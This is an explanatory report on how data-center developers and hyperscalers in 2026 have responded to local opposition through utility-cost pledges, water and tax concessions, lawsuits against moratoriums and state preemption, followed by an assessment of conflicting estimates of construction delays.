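According to Inside Climate News' *Big Tech Signs Trump Pledge to Pay Data-Center Power Costs*, the pledge is voluntary and companies can leave it at any time, although President Trump had described it as mandatory. In July, more than 200 utilities, developers, states and others joined. There still seems to be no penalty for breaking the pledge, according to Engadget's *More than 200 companies sign Trump's 'pledge' to protect consumers*.

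A developer's promise about electricity costs becomes binding through a contract with a utility or a rate that state regulators approve. Ari Peskoe, who directs the Electricity Law Initiative at Harvard, told Inside Climate News that utilities don't charge data centers the full cost of upgrades, because utilities want to attract them and profit from the boom. A company can therefore meet the terms of its contract while other customers pay for part of its growth.

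The companies' own statements also leave some room for dispute. In *Supporting the White House Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026), Amanda Peterson Corio, Google's head of data center energy, commits the company to paying for all of its power and for new infrastructure costs "directly driven by our growth". A transmission line often serves many customers, so a utility and a data center can disagree about whose growth made it necessary. Microsoft's *Building Community-First AI Infrastructure* (2026) goes further by committing the company to ask utilities and regulators to set its rates high enough to cover the cost of serving it. In Wisconsin, Microsoft supports a separate rate that would charge "Very Large Customers" the cost of serving them.

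Some of the contracts have dollar figures. White House's *President Trump’s Ratepayer Protection Pledge Secures American AI Dominance, Protects Consumers* (2026) lists these:

- In Mississippi, Amazon's agreement with the utility Entergy is worth roughly $2 billion to other customers.
- In Indiana, arrangements with Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, will return at least $1.4 billion to customers of the utility NiSource over 15 years, or about $93 million a year.
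- In Louisiana, Meta pays the whole cost of connecting its data center in Richland Parish.

The administration published these figures to promote its own pledge, and the savings are mostly forecasts. The figures also don't show how much the companies would have paid under ordinary rates, which residents would need to know to judge the size of the concession.

**Credits on household bills** are a version of the same offer with a political advantage, because residents can see a credit every month but can't see an increase that was avoided. Barkin and colleagues report that developers have begun to offer credits, but the example they link to is in Australia, where AirTrunk proposed an A$3.7 billion data center in New South Wales with a community package of A$37 million, or 1% of the cost.

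Joseph Bowring, the independent monitor of the PJM electricity market, said in March that even immediate compliance with the pledge would take at least two years to affect bills there, because PJM had already set prices for that period. A county board in the region voting in 2026 would therefore have to decide before it could see whether the pledge affected bills.

Amazon disputes that data centers are the main problem, and Garman blames rising prices on an outdated grid. InternetUA's *AWS припинила використовувати угоди про нерозголошення для дата-центрів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a BBC report, cites an independent watchdog's contrary finding that data centers were the main cause of a 76% rise in prices over a year in the largest US grid. A company that promises to cover its own costs while denying that it raised anyone's bill will probably struggle to convince the people who pay those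 bills.

### Cooling, water and noise

Many older data centers cool their servers by evaporating water. Closed-loop cooling avoids most of that loss. Microsoft's closed-loop design in Wisconsin and Georgia uses no drinking water for cooling. Google assesses the local watershed before it builds and promises to use air cooling or recycled water where the water supply is at high risk.

Latitude Media noted that Google had announced its water practices over several years before publicizing them together. The companies' spending on water projects is easier to identify as a response to the opposition. In June, Google pledged $500 million for local water and wastewater projects (Willson, 2026). Microsoft is paying for more than $25 million of water and sewer work near its data center in Leesburg, Virginia. In Quincy, Washington, it worked with the city on a plant that treats and reuses cooling water.

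Some local governments now require closed-loop cooling. San Angelo, Texas, does so and also limits the first fill to 8 gallons per square foot and the water added each year to 3% of the loop's volume, Iceotope reports. A 500,000-square-foot building could therefore take up to 4 million gallons at the start and 120,000 gallons a year afterward. Greenwood County, South Carolina, also requires a closed loop, and Texas Governor Greg Abbott has recommended that his state's legislature do the same in 2027.

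Closed-loop cooling can still cause problems for water treatment plants when an operator flushes the pipes. The public utilities board in Cheyenne, Wyoming, stopped accepting the flushed wastewater from all data centers after a bacterium put two plants out of service and the board traced it to a hyperscaler's campus. Cheyenne rejected a moratorium on data centers, so even a city that welcomes them may refuse wastewater that the standard design produces.

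The companies have offered much less on **noise**. Microsoft's five community commitments cover electricity, water, jobs, taxes and local investment, but not noise. Garman says backup generators rarely run except for required tests, which addresses complaints about generators but not about the steady hum of cooling equipment. Closed-loop systems may make that hum harder to reduce because many use large fans or chillers to remove heat.

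An enforceable noise limit usually has to come from the local government, as a condition of approval. The developer then pays for quieter fans, enclosures or a greater distance from homes.

### Community funds and tax breaks

Amazon announced the largest community fund on the same day that it gave up NDAs. It will spend more than $1 billion over five years on education, job training, water and energy projects and other local priorities in places where it has data centers. ABC News' *Amazon to invest $1B into communities amid backlash against data center rollouts* (2026) reports Garman's statement that the company had already spent more than $1 billion in those communities over the previous three years. Unless the new total is well above $1 billion, Amazon will be spending less per year than before.

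The fund is also small compared with Amazon's building program. It averages a little over $200 million a year, about 0.1% of the $220 billion in capital investments Amazon expects to make in 2026, which include data centers and other technology. Still, a few million dollars could matter a great deal to a rural school district.

A community benefit agreement can make a developer's promise of money binding. The developer signs a contract to provide specific payments or services, and the other party can sue if it doesn't. These contracts are hard to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements* describes a search that turned up eight, and warns that tax breaks could be worth more than what the community receives. That would be the case if a county gave up $30 million in taxes to get a $10 million fund.

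Microsoft addresses that problem directly by promising not to ask local governments to lower its property taxes. Brad Smith, its president, called the wider plan "both the right thing to do and the smart thing" in an interview with GeekWire. Microsoft again cites Quincy, where county property tax revenue grew from roughly $60 million to more than $180 million over two decades as the company built more than 20 data centers. The growth is evidence of how much tax data centers can pay, but it came before the promise, so it doesn't show how much the promise adds.

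The promise covers local property tax but not state sales tax exemptions like the one in Texas, which can save a lot of money for a company that regularly replaces expensive chips.

| Promise | Who made it in 2026 | Known cost | What would make it binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| No NDAs with local governments | Microsoft, Amazon, Google; Meta is reviewing its use | None given | A state ban |
| Full power and grid costs | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI | Depends on each utility contract | A utility contract or an approved rate |
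| Less water, or recycled water | Microsoft, Google | $500 million for Google's water projects; over $25 million for Microsoft's in Leesburg | A local ordinance or permit condition |
| Community funds | Amazon | Over $1 billion in five years | A community benefit agreement |
| No local property tax breaks | Microsoft | None given | A written agreement, or a law ending the breaks |

Many of these concessions may soon be required. Barkin and colleagues expected rules on infrastructure costs and more openness even before the election, and the Ratepayer Protection Act has advanced in the U.S. House, according to Brookings. A company that makes them early gives up less than it seems to and may influence how legislators write the rules.

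### Generating power on site

Developers can avoid many arguments about the grid by generating their own power. The largest example is in Pecos County, West Texas, where Amazon is backing an off-grid gas plant to power a single campus. Between them, Stan and InternetUA report that the permits allow up to 7.65 GW of generation and 33 million tons of carbon dioxide a year.

The permit's 7.65 GW limit is more than nine times San Diego's average electricity use, but Amazon may build much less. A campus with no grid connection also needs spare turbines to cover breakdowns and maintenance, so the computers could never use the full 7.65 GW. The carbon limit of 33 million tons a year would let the plant run almost without a break. At full power all year, the plant would produce about 67 million megawatt-hours, so the limit allows roughly half a ton for each, which is a normal rate for gas turbines.

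Developers that build off-grid power avoid the wait for a grid connection, which mattered even more after Texas suspended its review of large connection requests in August. Neighbors also don't share the cost of new power lines, because the campus doesn't need any from the utility. In Abilene, the developer Crusoe is powering a new 900 MW campus entirely from its own gas plant and batteries, and the White House lists the project among the pledge's successes.

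In exchange, the developer owns a power station, which needs a state air permit. For a plant this large, federal law requires the permit before construction starts. The developer has to model the effect on local air and install the best available pollution controls, and the public can comment. In Texas, outside city limits, this may be the most important approval an off-grid campus needs, and the state froze it in the fall.

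When developers generate power on site, residents who worried about their bills may instead object to exhaust, turbine noise and a new gas pipeline. People in South Memphis, Tennessee, say that xAI ran gas turbines there without permits and polluted the area, and the NAACP has sued the company. In Pittsylvania County, Virginia, residents opposed a proposed data center with its own gas plant, and the developer withdrew the proposal in April 2025. The White House pledge includes no limits on pollution from the power plants that companies build to fulfill it.

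Most companies stay connected to the grid. Peskoe says that a data center with its own generators usually still needs a deal with a utility for backup power and transmission. Google is building some data centers beside new power plants in the hope of needing fewer new power lines, and Amazon has a deal to put one next to a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. PJM wants to move developers that bring their own power through its queue faster, so this concession could also save them time.

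### Choosing sites differently

The clearest change in how companies look for sites is their promise to talk to people sooner. Microsoft says it will share its expected power needs with utilities early, work with water utilities "from day one" and place liaisons in the main communities where it has data centers. Amazon holds open houses. Ending NDAs makes early consultation possible, since officials can't ask residents about a project they aren't allowed to name.

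When a developer is open about its plans, a landowner who knows that the buyer is a company like Microsoft can ask for more money, and opponents get several extra months to organize before a vote. A developer may accept both drawbacks if it thinks keeping the project secret would lose it the vote anyway. Clint Moses is a Republican legislator who represents Menomonie, Wisconsin, where the city signed a nondisclosure agreement and later put a data center on hold. He told Wisconsin Watch (2026) that Microsoft had realized that arriving "under darkness" didn't work.

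There is little evidence so far that hyperscalers are shrinking projects to avoid rules that apply only above a certain size. Sarasota County, Florida, has halted projects of 50 MW or more until at least July 2027, and Minneapolis paused new facilities above 350,000 square feet for six months. A developer in Sarasota County could plan a 49 MW building and expand later. Other places have set thresholds too low for any AI campus. La Crosse County, Wisconsin, stops anything that draws more than 2 MW, and Santa Fe County, New Mexico, cut its limit from 100 MW to 1 MW. Splitting up one campus would also look to residents like the kind of concealment the companies say they have given up.

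Phased construction is more common, and it suits the companies even where there is no opposition. In Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, Microsoft is finishing one data center, has started a second and has approval for 15 more over ten years, according to the Milwaukee Journal Sentinel's *Microsoft vows to end secret data center agreements with local governments*. A company that builds in phases can still seek approval for every building at once, which protects the later ones better than applying for each in turn.

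Investors quoted in Axios' *Data center investors are overlooking the political risks* expect companies to avoid states that become too difficult. They said plenty of other states could take new projects or expand existing ones, and many thought the opposition would fade after the midterms. November's local ballot measures already cast doubt on that last prediction. Companies would also find it harder to avoid Texas, which combines gas, land and a huge amount of planned construction. One Wall Street executive told Axios they wouldn't "overweight or underweight any one state", which doesn't sound like a retreat from contested places.

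### Do the concessions work?

Microsoft's two projects in Racine County, Wisconsin, make the most useful comparison because they share a developer and a county. Microsoft signed no NDA in either place. Mount Pleasant approved Microsoft's campus, where the company has committed about $7.3 billion, but Microsoft withdrew from Caledonia after residents objected. Avoiding NDAs was therefore not enough to win approval in Caledonia, and it doesn't explain why the results differed.

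The land is a likely explanation for the different outcomes. Mount Pleasant had already set aside a large industrial area for a factory that Foxconn mostly never built, while Microsoft needed Caledonia to rezone the site. The Caledonia proposal also came before the January 2026 commitments, so it can't show how residents would have responded to the full package.

| Project | What the developer offered | Result |
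|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin | No NDA; closed-loop cooling; support for a separate rate for very large customers | Under construction, with 15 more buildings approved |
| Stratos, Box Elder County, Utah | On-site power; water rights already attached to the land | County approved it; opponents sought a referendum |
| Microsoft, Caledonia, Wisconsin | No NDA | Withdrawn in October 2025 |
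| North Tonawanda, New York | Closed-loop cooling | Blocked by an extended moratorium |
| Inver Grove Heights, Minnesota | Closed-loop cooling | Blocked by a moratorium |
| Pittsylvania County, Virginia | Its own gas plant | Withdrawn in April 2025 |

Iceotope concludes from cases like these that better engineering doesn't guarantee approval. A single rejected project is enough to prove this. But the table can't show that concessions are useless, because a developer might use them to raise its chances of approval from 30% to 60% and still be rejected four times in ten.

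A simple count of wins and losses would probably make concessions look less effective than they are, because developers have most reason to offer them where opposition is strongest. Even if projects with generous offers fail more often than projects that faced little opposition, the offers may have helped. A count could also overstate the effect of concessions. For example, a company that now uses closed-loop cooling everywhere may include it in a project that would have been approved without it.

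The two closed-loop cases are also weaker evidence than they look, because moratoriums stopped both. A moratorium normally applies to every project of a given kind, so the council doesn't have to judge a particular design. Concessions are most likely to work when a board votes on one project and can make the offer a condition of approval. In the third quarter of 2026, such votes ended more projects than zoning bans did, and better terms might have changed some of those results. Under a zoning ban, no offer can help unless the government changes the ban.

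A better test would compare rezoning votes in the same state by what each developer had offered before the hearing, controlling for the size of the project and the strength of the opposition. With enough cases, it could separate the effect of lower power bills from that of quieter fans. Nobody seems to have done this yet, and the most important promises are too recent for many votes to have followed them.

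Polls give some evidence that the companies are addressing the right complaints. ABC News reports that a majority of Americans are very or extremely concerned about how data centers affect nearby electricity prices or water supplies, the subjects of the companies' most detailed pledges. But about six in ten also support limiting the number of new data centers. According to Brookings, some opponents fear that AI will take jobs or give a few companies too much power. Redesigning the cooling system and paying the whole electricity bill may not change the minds of people who object to AI itself.

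## How have developers fought restrictions in court and politics?

If a developer offers better terms and still loses a vote, it can sue the local government or ask a higher level of government to overrule it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* reported that AI firms had begun filing lawsuits after repeated local defeats and were already winning some. Two of the quickest wins came when local governments backed down before a judge ruled. In cases that reached a ruling, some judges have sided with developers and others with local governments.

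### The usual grounds for a lawsuit

Most of the suits use one or more of these arguments:

- **Vested rights.** The project was far enough along to be protected from the new rules.
- **Exclusionary zoning.** The local code leaves no place at all for a lawful use of land.
- **Lack of authority.** The state never gave the local government the power it used.
- **Faulty procedure.** The government skipped a notice, a hearing or a finding that state law requires.

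A ban's procedure is often the easiest part to challenge, because many towns acted in a hurry. In Andover, New Jersey, a developer says the township "improperly and unlawfully adopted" its ban under the state's land-use law, according to Township Journal. In Chatham County, North Carolina, ECO TIP West argues, separately from its vested-right claim, that the county broke the state law on moratoriums (Dixon, 2026, *Developer Fights NC County's Data Center Moratorium*). The developer K-Nova went directly to the Ohio Supreme Court for an order that would make the village of Commercial Point vote on the company's site plan despite an 18-month moratorium, according to Scioto Post's *Data Center Developer K-Nova Sues Commercial Point in Ohio Supreme Court*.

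Many developers add claims under the US Constitution, which can bring money damages. The Fifth Amendment requires a government to pay for private property it takes, and courts sometimes treat a rule that destroys the value of land as a taking. That argument is hard to make against a one-year pause. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

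Hexa Builders has tried a newer argument against Monroe Township, New Jersey, which denied its application for a million-square-foot data center and banned data centers. The company is suing for $300 million. One of its 20 claims is that the ban violates the First Amendment by restricting electronic communications, according to Janoski (2026), in *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026) reports that the case moved to federal court, and that in late July the township asked for the case to be dismissed while Hexa tried to return it to state court.

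### Saline Township: a settlement in five weeks

The board of Saline Township, a Michigan farming community of 2,277 people, voted 4–1 on 10 September 2025 against rezoning 575 acres of farmland for the $16 billion campus intended for OpenAI and Oracle. Two days later, the landowners and an affiliate of the developer Related Digital sued in Washtenaw County Circuit Court.

Related Digital accused Saline Township, Michigan, of exclusionary zoning. A Michigan local government can't totally ban a lawful and economically viable land use if it has land for that use and there is a "demonstrated need" (Michigan Public, 2026). Saline Township's code included an industrial district that would have allowed a data center, but the township had put no land in it. Related Digital's lawyers called the district "mere window dressing", according to Inside Climate News' *Data Center Developer Takes a Small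 Michigan Farming Community to Court*.

The township's attorney, Fred Lucas, warned residents that the other side might add a claim for damages. Planet Detroit (2025) reported that he cited a northern Michigan township recently ordered to pay $50 million in a zoning dispute, though he called such outcomes rare. For Saline Township, $50 million would be about $22,000 per resident. The board voted 4–1 to settle, and only the supervisor, James Marion, preferred to take the chance in court.

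The settlement became a consent judgment, an agreement that a court enters as its own order. Related Digital agreed to pay $4 million for farmland preservation, $2 million for community projects and $8 million for fire services. It also accepted a 55-decibel noise limit, gave up water cooling and promised not to expand, according to Planet Detroit (2025). A court can enforce these terms, unlike most of hyperscalers' voluntary promises.

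Lucas called the deal "the lesser of two evils" and said the township would have had none of these protections if it had lost in court. One resident, Tim Bruneau, thought the township should have asked for far more. The one-time payments come to less than 0.1% of the project's cost. WEMU (2026) reported that in February 2026 a judge rejected another resident's attempt to intervene, partly because she had missed a 30-day deadline. Construction was already underway.

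The denial delayed the campus by about five weeks. Lucas thought other communities might be better able to refuse, because much of Saline Township's difficulty came from having no industrial land.

### Hill County and the weak powers of Texas counties

Local authority differs by state, and Texas counties generally can't zone because they have only the powers the legislature gives them. The political scientist Matthew Wilson told KERA News (2026) that counties are "entirely subservient to state government". Developers have responded by choosing land outside city limits. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that 12% of existing Texas data centers are there, compared with nearly half of planned ones.

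On 12 May 2026, commissioners in Hill County, south of Fort Worth, voted 3–2 for a one-year pause on data center construction outside its cities. It appears to have been the first moratorium by a Texas county. The county's attorney, David Holmes, had told the commissioners he didn't believe they had the authority, Lakelander (2026) reported. Holmes relied on an opinion about solar farms from the state attorney general's office. The office had found no specific county power to ban solar farms, and doubted that powers over roads and public health extended that far, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas counties don’t have the power to ban solar farms* (2023).

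Such opinions don't bind a court, and the question was more open than Holmes suggested. Robert Paterson, a land-use specialist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state had no good test case. He thought Hill County was on "good grounds" because its pause had an end date and a public health purpose. Commissioner Jim Holcomb hoped state leaders would see the vote as "a plea for help" rather than defiance.

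Hill County repealed its moratorium before the county became the test case. On 27 May, RCM Hill, a company with contracts to buy more than 800 acres, sued in federal court for $100 million. It said the moratorium threatened its ability to meet the state's requirements for seeking a grid connection. On 4 June, the commissioners voted unanimously to replace the moratorium with a checklist of information that developers must provide.

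K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026), a law firm's advice to project investors, says the repeal appears to confirm that Texas counties lack broad authority to stop projects. The repeal is weak evidence for that, because a rural county has good reason to avoid a $100 million claim even if it expects to win. The firm's warning that a checklist can change a project's cost and timing as much as a ban is more convincing. The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas county rescinds its data center moratorium after $100 million lawsuit* (2026) reports that the county's top official, Judge Shane Brassell, still considered the moratorium a success because some of the less honest developers had left while it was in force.

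### Local governments that won

Hood County, also near Fort Worth, rejected a moratorium twice but tightened its development rules in March 2026. Buildings and paving could cover only 10% of a site, down from 50%, and developers had to disclose more about water and power.

Two companies then sued because the commissioners had delayed votes on their campuses, Project Red and Project Yellow. Texas law gives local governments 30 days to act on certain development plans, and the companies argued that their projects were automatically approved because the county had missed that deadline. The county replied that the law didn't cover the companies' concept plans. On 21 July, District Judge Bryan Bufkin dismissed the suit with prejudice, which means the companies can't bring the same claims again. They indicated that they would appeal, according to KTTZ's *Hood County judge dismisses lawsuit seeking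 automatic approval of proposed data centers* (2026).

The county won the right to keep reviewing the projects, but that does not give it the right to refuse them. Another developer, Pacifico Energy, has sued over the power to refuse, arguing that the county cannot deny a project over water. The commissioners had approved Pacifico's 862-acre Fort Spunky campus, then revoked the approval after a local utility refused to supply water.

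In Nashville, the dispute is about when a developer's right to build becomes protected from new rules. DC Blox paid $23 million in July 2026 for a data center site beside the city's zoo. The site is small by AI standards, but more than half a million people signed a petition against the project. The city had a six-month moratorium on permits, and in July it also banned large data centers within half a mile of a zoo. DC Blox sued in federal court on 11 August, calling the moratorium a "targeted attack" on one company, according to Nashville Banner's *DC Blox sues Metro over new regulations delaying data center*.

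In October, the judge dismissed most of the case and refused to block the rules in the meantime. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reports that one reason was that DC Blox had been inconsistent about what property interest it was claiming. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the company could refile.

The city's own zoning administrator, Joel Hargis, sided with DC Blox. He had classified the building as a warehouse, which the old zoning allowed, and wrote that Tennessee law required the city to apply the rules in force when the company filed its application. The Nashville Focal's *Nashville Data Center Moratorium Lifts as Court and Zoning Hearings Converge* (2026) quotes a council member's objection that a developer could then "draw a snowman on a piece of paper" and claim a vested right. On 3 December, the zoning appeals board unanimously ruled against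 DC Blox, so the new rules apply and the project can't go ahead for now, according to The Nashville Focal's *Metro Zoning Board Rejects DC BLOX Data Center Near Nashville Zoo* (2026).

Opponents also sue, sometimes to challenge a local government's approval of a project. In Imperial County, California, the city of Imperial and the Sierra Club challenged the county's approval of a 330 MW data center. *Imperial County Judge Halts Proposed AI Data Center, Orders Full Environmental Review* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 9 September, Judge Brooks Anderholt ruled that the county should have completed a full environmental review before it merged the lots for the site. Two weeks later, the court ruled against the county's attempt to restrict data centers because it found too little evidence of an immediate threat to justify an emergency moratorium, according to *Imperial County judge rules on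 data center freeze* (Dodd, 2026).

| Place | Court | Main claim | Outcome | Effect on the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saline Township, Michigan | County circuit court | Exclusionary zoning | Settled, October 2025 | Under construction |
| Hill County, Texas | Federal district court | No authority; taking of property | County repealed its moratorium, June 2026 | Can proceed, subject to a checklist |
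| Hood County, Texas | State district court | Missed 30-day deadline | County won, July 2026 | Still needs county approval |
| Imperial County, California | State superior court | No full environmental review | Opponents won, September 2026 | Halted until the review |
| Nashville, Tennessee | Federal district court | Unequal treatment; vested right | Mostly dismissed, October 2026 | Blocked for now |

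The governments that gave in did so within weeks, while those that fought have mostly kept their restrictions so far. These five cases suggest that the threat of damages makes a small government back down sooner than a court ruling would. They don't show that fighting usually works for governments, because those with weak cases are more likely to settle. A developer that challenges a short moratorium may not get a ruling until after it ends. Nashville's expired on 1 December, less than four months after DC Blox sued.

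None of the developers in the table is a hyperscaler. A hyperscaler that has promised to be a good neighbor has an obvious reason to leave lawsuits to its development partner, and it can still lease the building afterward.

Some moratoriums end without a lawsuit. In Logan County, Illinois, the state's attorney declared a 12-month moratorium invalid less than two months after the county board approved it. That allowed Hut 8's proposed $5 billion data center to return to the review process (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

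### Lobbying, unions and lost elections

Developers lobby hardest just before a vote. Holcomb said many of them called him the night before Hill County's vote, some as late as 10 p.m. In Hood County, representatives of one project invited Commissioner Dave Eagle to a private meeting to "razzle and dazzle" him, as he put it, and then asked for a property tax waiver. Eagle refused and became one of the county's leading supporters of a moratorium.

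The largest companies also pay to influence opinion nationally. In late 2025, Meta ran television advertisements that presented its data center in Altoona, Iowa, as a source of local jobs. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that supports candidates who favor lighter AI regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Money for congressional races does little to sway county commissioners. Much of the fund's spending also concerns AI laws rather than land use, so it is a poor measure of what the industry spends against local bans.

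Construction unions are probably a more useful ally, because they have members in the places where companies want to build. The International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers says the boom is creating a "new generation of IBEW jobs", according to the opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. Most of the work at any one site is temporary. A Hood County proposal would employ 2,000 people at the peak of construction and 220 afterward. Electricians can move on to the next campus, so their union benefits from a steady series of projects, but the town gets only the permanent jobs.

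Officials who approve projects can lose their seats. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed several city council members who had backed a data center expected to create 150 jobs. In July, residents of Granbury, the Hood County seat, began recall efforts against five city leaders over another project. But rejecting a project can bring a lawsuit. Hood County Commissioner Kevin Andrews told The Texas Tribune that he was elected to represent people's opinions but also had to "follow the law … and not get the county sued."

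### State laws that limit local bans

Developers can avoid fighting restrictions in each county by persuading the state legislature to limit local powers. West Virginia limited them in 2025 with House Bill 2014, which prevents counties and cities from applying their zoning and noise rules to data centers that the state has certified as "high impact".

In Texas, a letter from State Senator Paul Bettencourt affected Hood County's vote on a data center moratorium. The county's commissioners had put off a decision in January 2026. In February, on the day they first voted, Bettencourt asked the attorney general to investigate any county that adopted a moratorium. He argued that a state law, HB 2559, didn't permit such moratoriums, according to the Dallas Observer. The county attorney read the letter aloud at the meeting, and the commissioners rejected the moratorium 3–2.

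Such laws may be harder to pass now that supporters of limits have won nearly all of November's ballot measures on data centers.

### What Trump's orders can override

In July 2025, President Trump signed *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, an order for projects that need more than 100 MW of new load. It directed federal agencies to simplify environmental reviews, speed up permits under the clean air and water laws, and make federal land available.

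Those steps help a developer that needs to fill a wetland or cross federal land, but they don't rezone its site. Zoning power comes from the states, so a president can't cancel a county's ordinance by instructing federal agencies. The order also leaves states free to deny a permit under their own stricter rules. Stan describes local restrictions as slowing projects that the federal government is trying to speed up.

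Federal land is the main exception because local zoning generally doesn't bind the federal government there. A data center campus on a military base could avoid a county vote, but it would still need electricity and water, often from state-regulated utilities.

Congress could go further, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state and local ones. A possible model is the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which leaves decisions about cell towers to local governments but doesn't let them prohibit wireless service altogether and requires them to give written reasons for a denial. The administration has been reluctant to seek anything similar for data centers. In a December 2025 order, Trump asked for a federal law to override many state AI rules, but he excluded state laws on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

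### Calls for a national moratorium

Some Democrats want Congress to use the same power to stop construction. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act, which would halt construction of new data centers above 20 MW nationwide until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Ocasio-Cortez argued that the country needs a framework for the "existential harm AI poses to our society", a much broader complaint than noise or water.

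The idea of a national moratorium gained more prominent supporters after the midterms. In November, several leading House Democrats called for one, including Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, according to a news summary published alongside McLaren's article. His support matters because the committee helps decide which bills reach a vote.

Companies couldn't avoid a national moratorium by building in another county or state, so it would affect them far more than the local ones have. But it is unlikely to become law while Trump is president, because he could veto it and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

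### Who should decide?

Bettencourt argues for state control because Texas can't let counties block growth with "a crazy patchwork quilt" of regulations. Ryan Hughes, who is developing three data centers in Hood County, says that political opposition "does not create new county powers". The economic argument for state control is that a county board has little reason to consider most of the benefits, because people all over the country use the computing while the noise and water use affect one place.

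The Washington Examiner piece compares the moratoriums to the campaign against nuclear power. After US utilities stopped ordering reactors in the late 1970s, suppliers and skilled workers left the industry, and the country struggled to start building again decades later. The comparison is a fair warning about a long national halt, but it fits the local moratoriums poorly because companies are still building elsewhere and spending more each year.

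Supporters of local control answer that residents have to live with the result and that local officials often ask questions nobody else has asked. Of seven proposals submitted to Hood County, six gave no estimate of power use and two gave no projection for water. Eagle objected that commissioners had to approve projects with "too many unanswered questions". These gaps are a strong argument for disclosure, but a state could require the same information, as Texas did in its August audit.

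Local control also doesn't guarantee that residents decide. In June, a Maryland judge agreed with developers that Frederick County voters couldn't hold a referendum on a data center zone because, under the county's charter, an ordinance isn't a law that voters can challenge that way (Berg, 2026, *Md. Voters Can't Weigh In On Data Center Zone, Judge Rules*). When a county approves a campus, its neighbors may also share the same grid or aquifer but have had no vote.

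Michigan's rule is a reasonable compromise in principle. A town can decide where data centers go and on what conditions, but it can't ban them everywhere within its borders if there is a proven need. In Saline Township, the board settled before a court decided whether the need was proven. To protect small towns as well as developers, a state with such a rule could limit damages in zoning cases so that a town could afford to wait for a ruling.

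## How much delay comes from causes other than local opposition?

A data center can open years late even after its developer wins a zoning vote or lawsuit, because the project also needs a grid connection, transformers, electricians, chips and loans. In the spring of 2026, news outlets reported that half of the US data center capacity due that year would be delayed or cancelled. That claim came from a worldwide estimate and was mainly about electrical equipment.

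### Where the claim came from

*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026), a 24 February report from the energy research firm Sightline Climate, covers 777 data centers above 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that was under construction, and the other 11 GW showed no visible progress. A large data center typically takes 12 to 18 months to build, so few of the unstarted projects could open by December.

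On those figures, more than two-thirds of the 16 GW would be late. Wang's estimate was lower because she relied on data from 2025, when 26% of expected capacity slipped and another 10% of projects postponed their openings. She wrote that it "wouldn't be surprising" if 30–50% of the 2026 capacity were delayed. Sightline Climate (2026) described this as a global figure in a March press release. Latitude Media reported that Sightline attributed the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, and that a quarter of the 140 projects hadn't disclosed how they would get electricity.

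Others stated the estimate more strongly as they repeated it. On the day it came out, Hiar (2026) wrote in *Data center construction delays grow* that about a third of the year's data centers would be late "or may never be built at all". On 1 April, Bloomberg cited Sightline's US figures, about 12 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction, in an article about American dependence on Chinese electrical parts. Semafor summarized Bloomberg as reporting that nearly half of the year's projects were expected to be delayed or cancelled. Tom's Hardware's *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled* reported that forecast as something that had already happened. TechSpot applied the global figures of 140 projects and 16 GW to the United States alone, and TechRadar's *If one piece of your supply chain is delayed* gave the planned capacity as 12–16 GW, apparently merging the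 US and global totals.

In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) credited the claim to a firm called Currence, which was also tracking 777 data centers, with 16 GW due in 2026 and 5 GW under construction. Currence is the new name of Sightline Climate, which changed it in June, according to its founders' newsletter (Zou and Taylor, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*). None of the figures had changed after five months of construction, so this was almost certainly the February estimate repeated rather than a second finding.

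### SemiAnalysis's reply

In their June reply, Knuhtsen and colleagues rejected both numbers in Bloomberg's comparison. They say 5 GW is far too low, because satellite images show more than that under construction at the two largest hyperscalers' own sites, not counting what other firms are building to lease.

They think the 12 GW includes projects that were never likely to open in 2026. Energy Abundance announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with the first 300 MW due that year, but satellite images show no work on the site. In San Marcos, Texas, Cloudburst planned to open 50 MW of a 1.2 GW campus in 2026. Some public estimates date the whole campus to 2026, so their delay totals include 1,150 MW that the developer never promised for that year.

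SemiAnalysis also relies on its year-end forecast for sites that hyperscalers build themselves, which had changed by only about 1%. But a forecast that already leaves out doubtful projects hardly changes when those projects fail.

The two firms were largely answering different questions. Sightline estimated how many announced opening dates developers would miss, while SemiAnalysis estimated how much capacity would come online. A developer that promises a gigawatt for 2026 without a customer or a grid agreement will miss its date, which supports Sightline's estimate but doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis's.

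They disagree about how much was under construction, and a third estimate is closer to SemiAnalysis's. The investment bank Jefferies found 12 GW under construction out of 24 GW planned for 2026, according to WireByte's *US Datacenter Capacity Delays Raise Concerns* (2026). Jefferies listed double counting of planned capacity among the reasons for the gap. The share under construction is again half, but of a much larger total.

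### What has been built in 2026

Full-year figures don't exist yet, but those for the first half of 2026 don't suggest that half the year's capacity will fail to arrive. North America had 66 GW under construction at midyear (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*, a summary of research by the property firm JLL), up from 35 GW at the end of 2025 (Data Center Frontier, *JLL*). In six months, Dallas–Fort Worth completed more than 2 GW and the Austin–San Antonio area 1.7 GW, together about 40% of what all of North America delivered in 2025.

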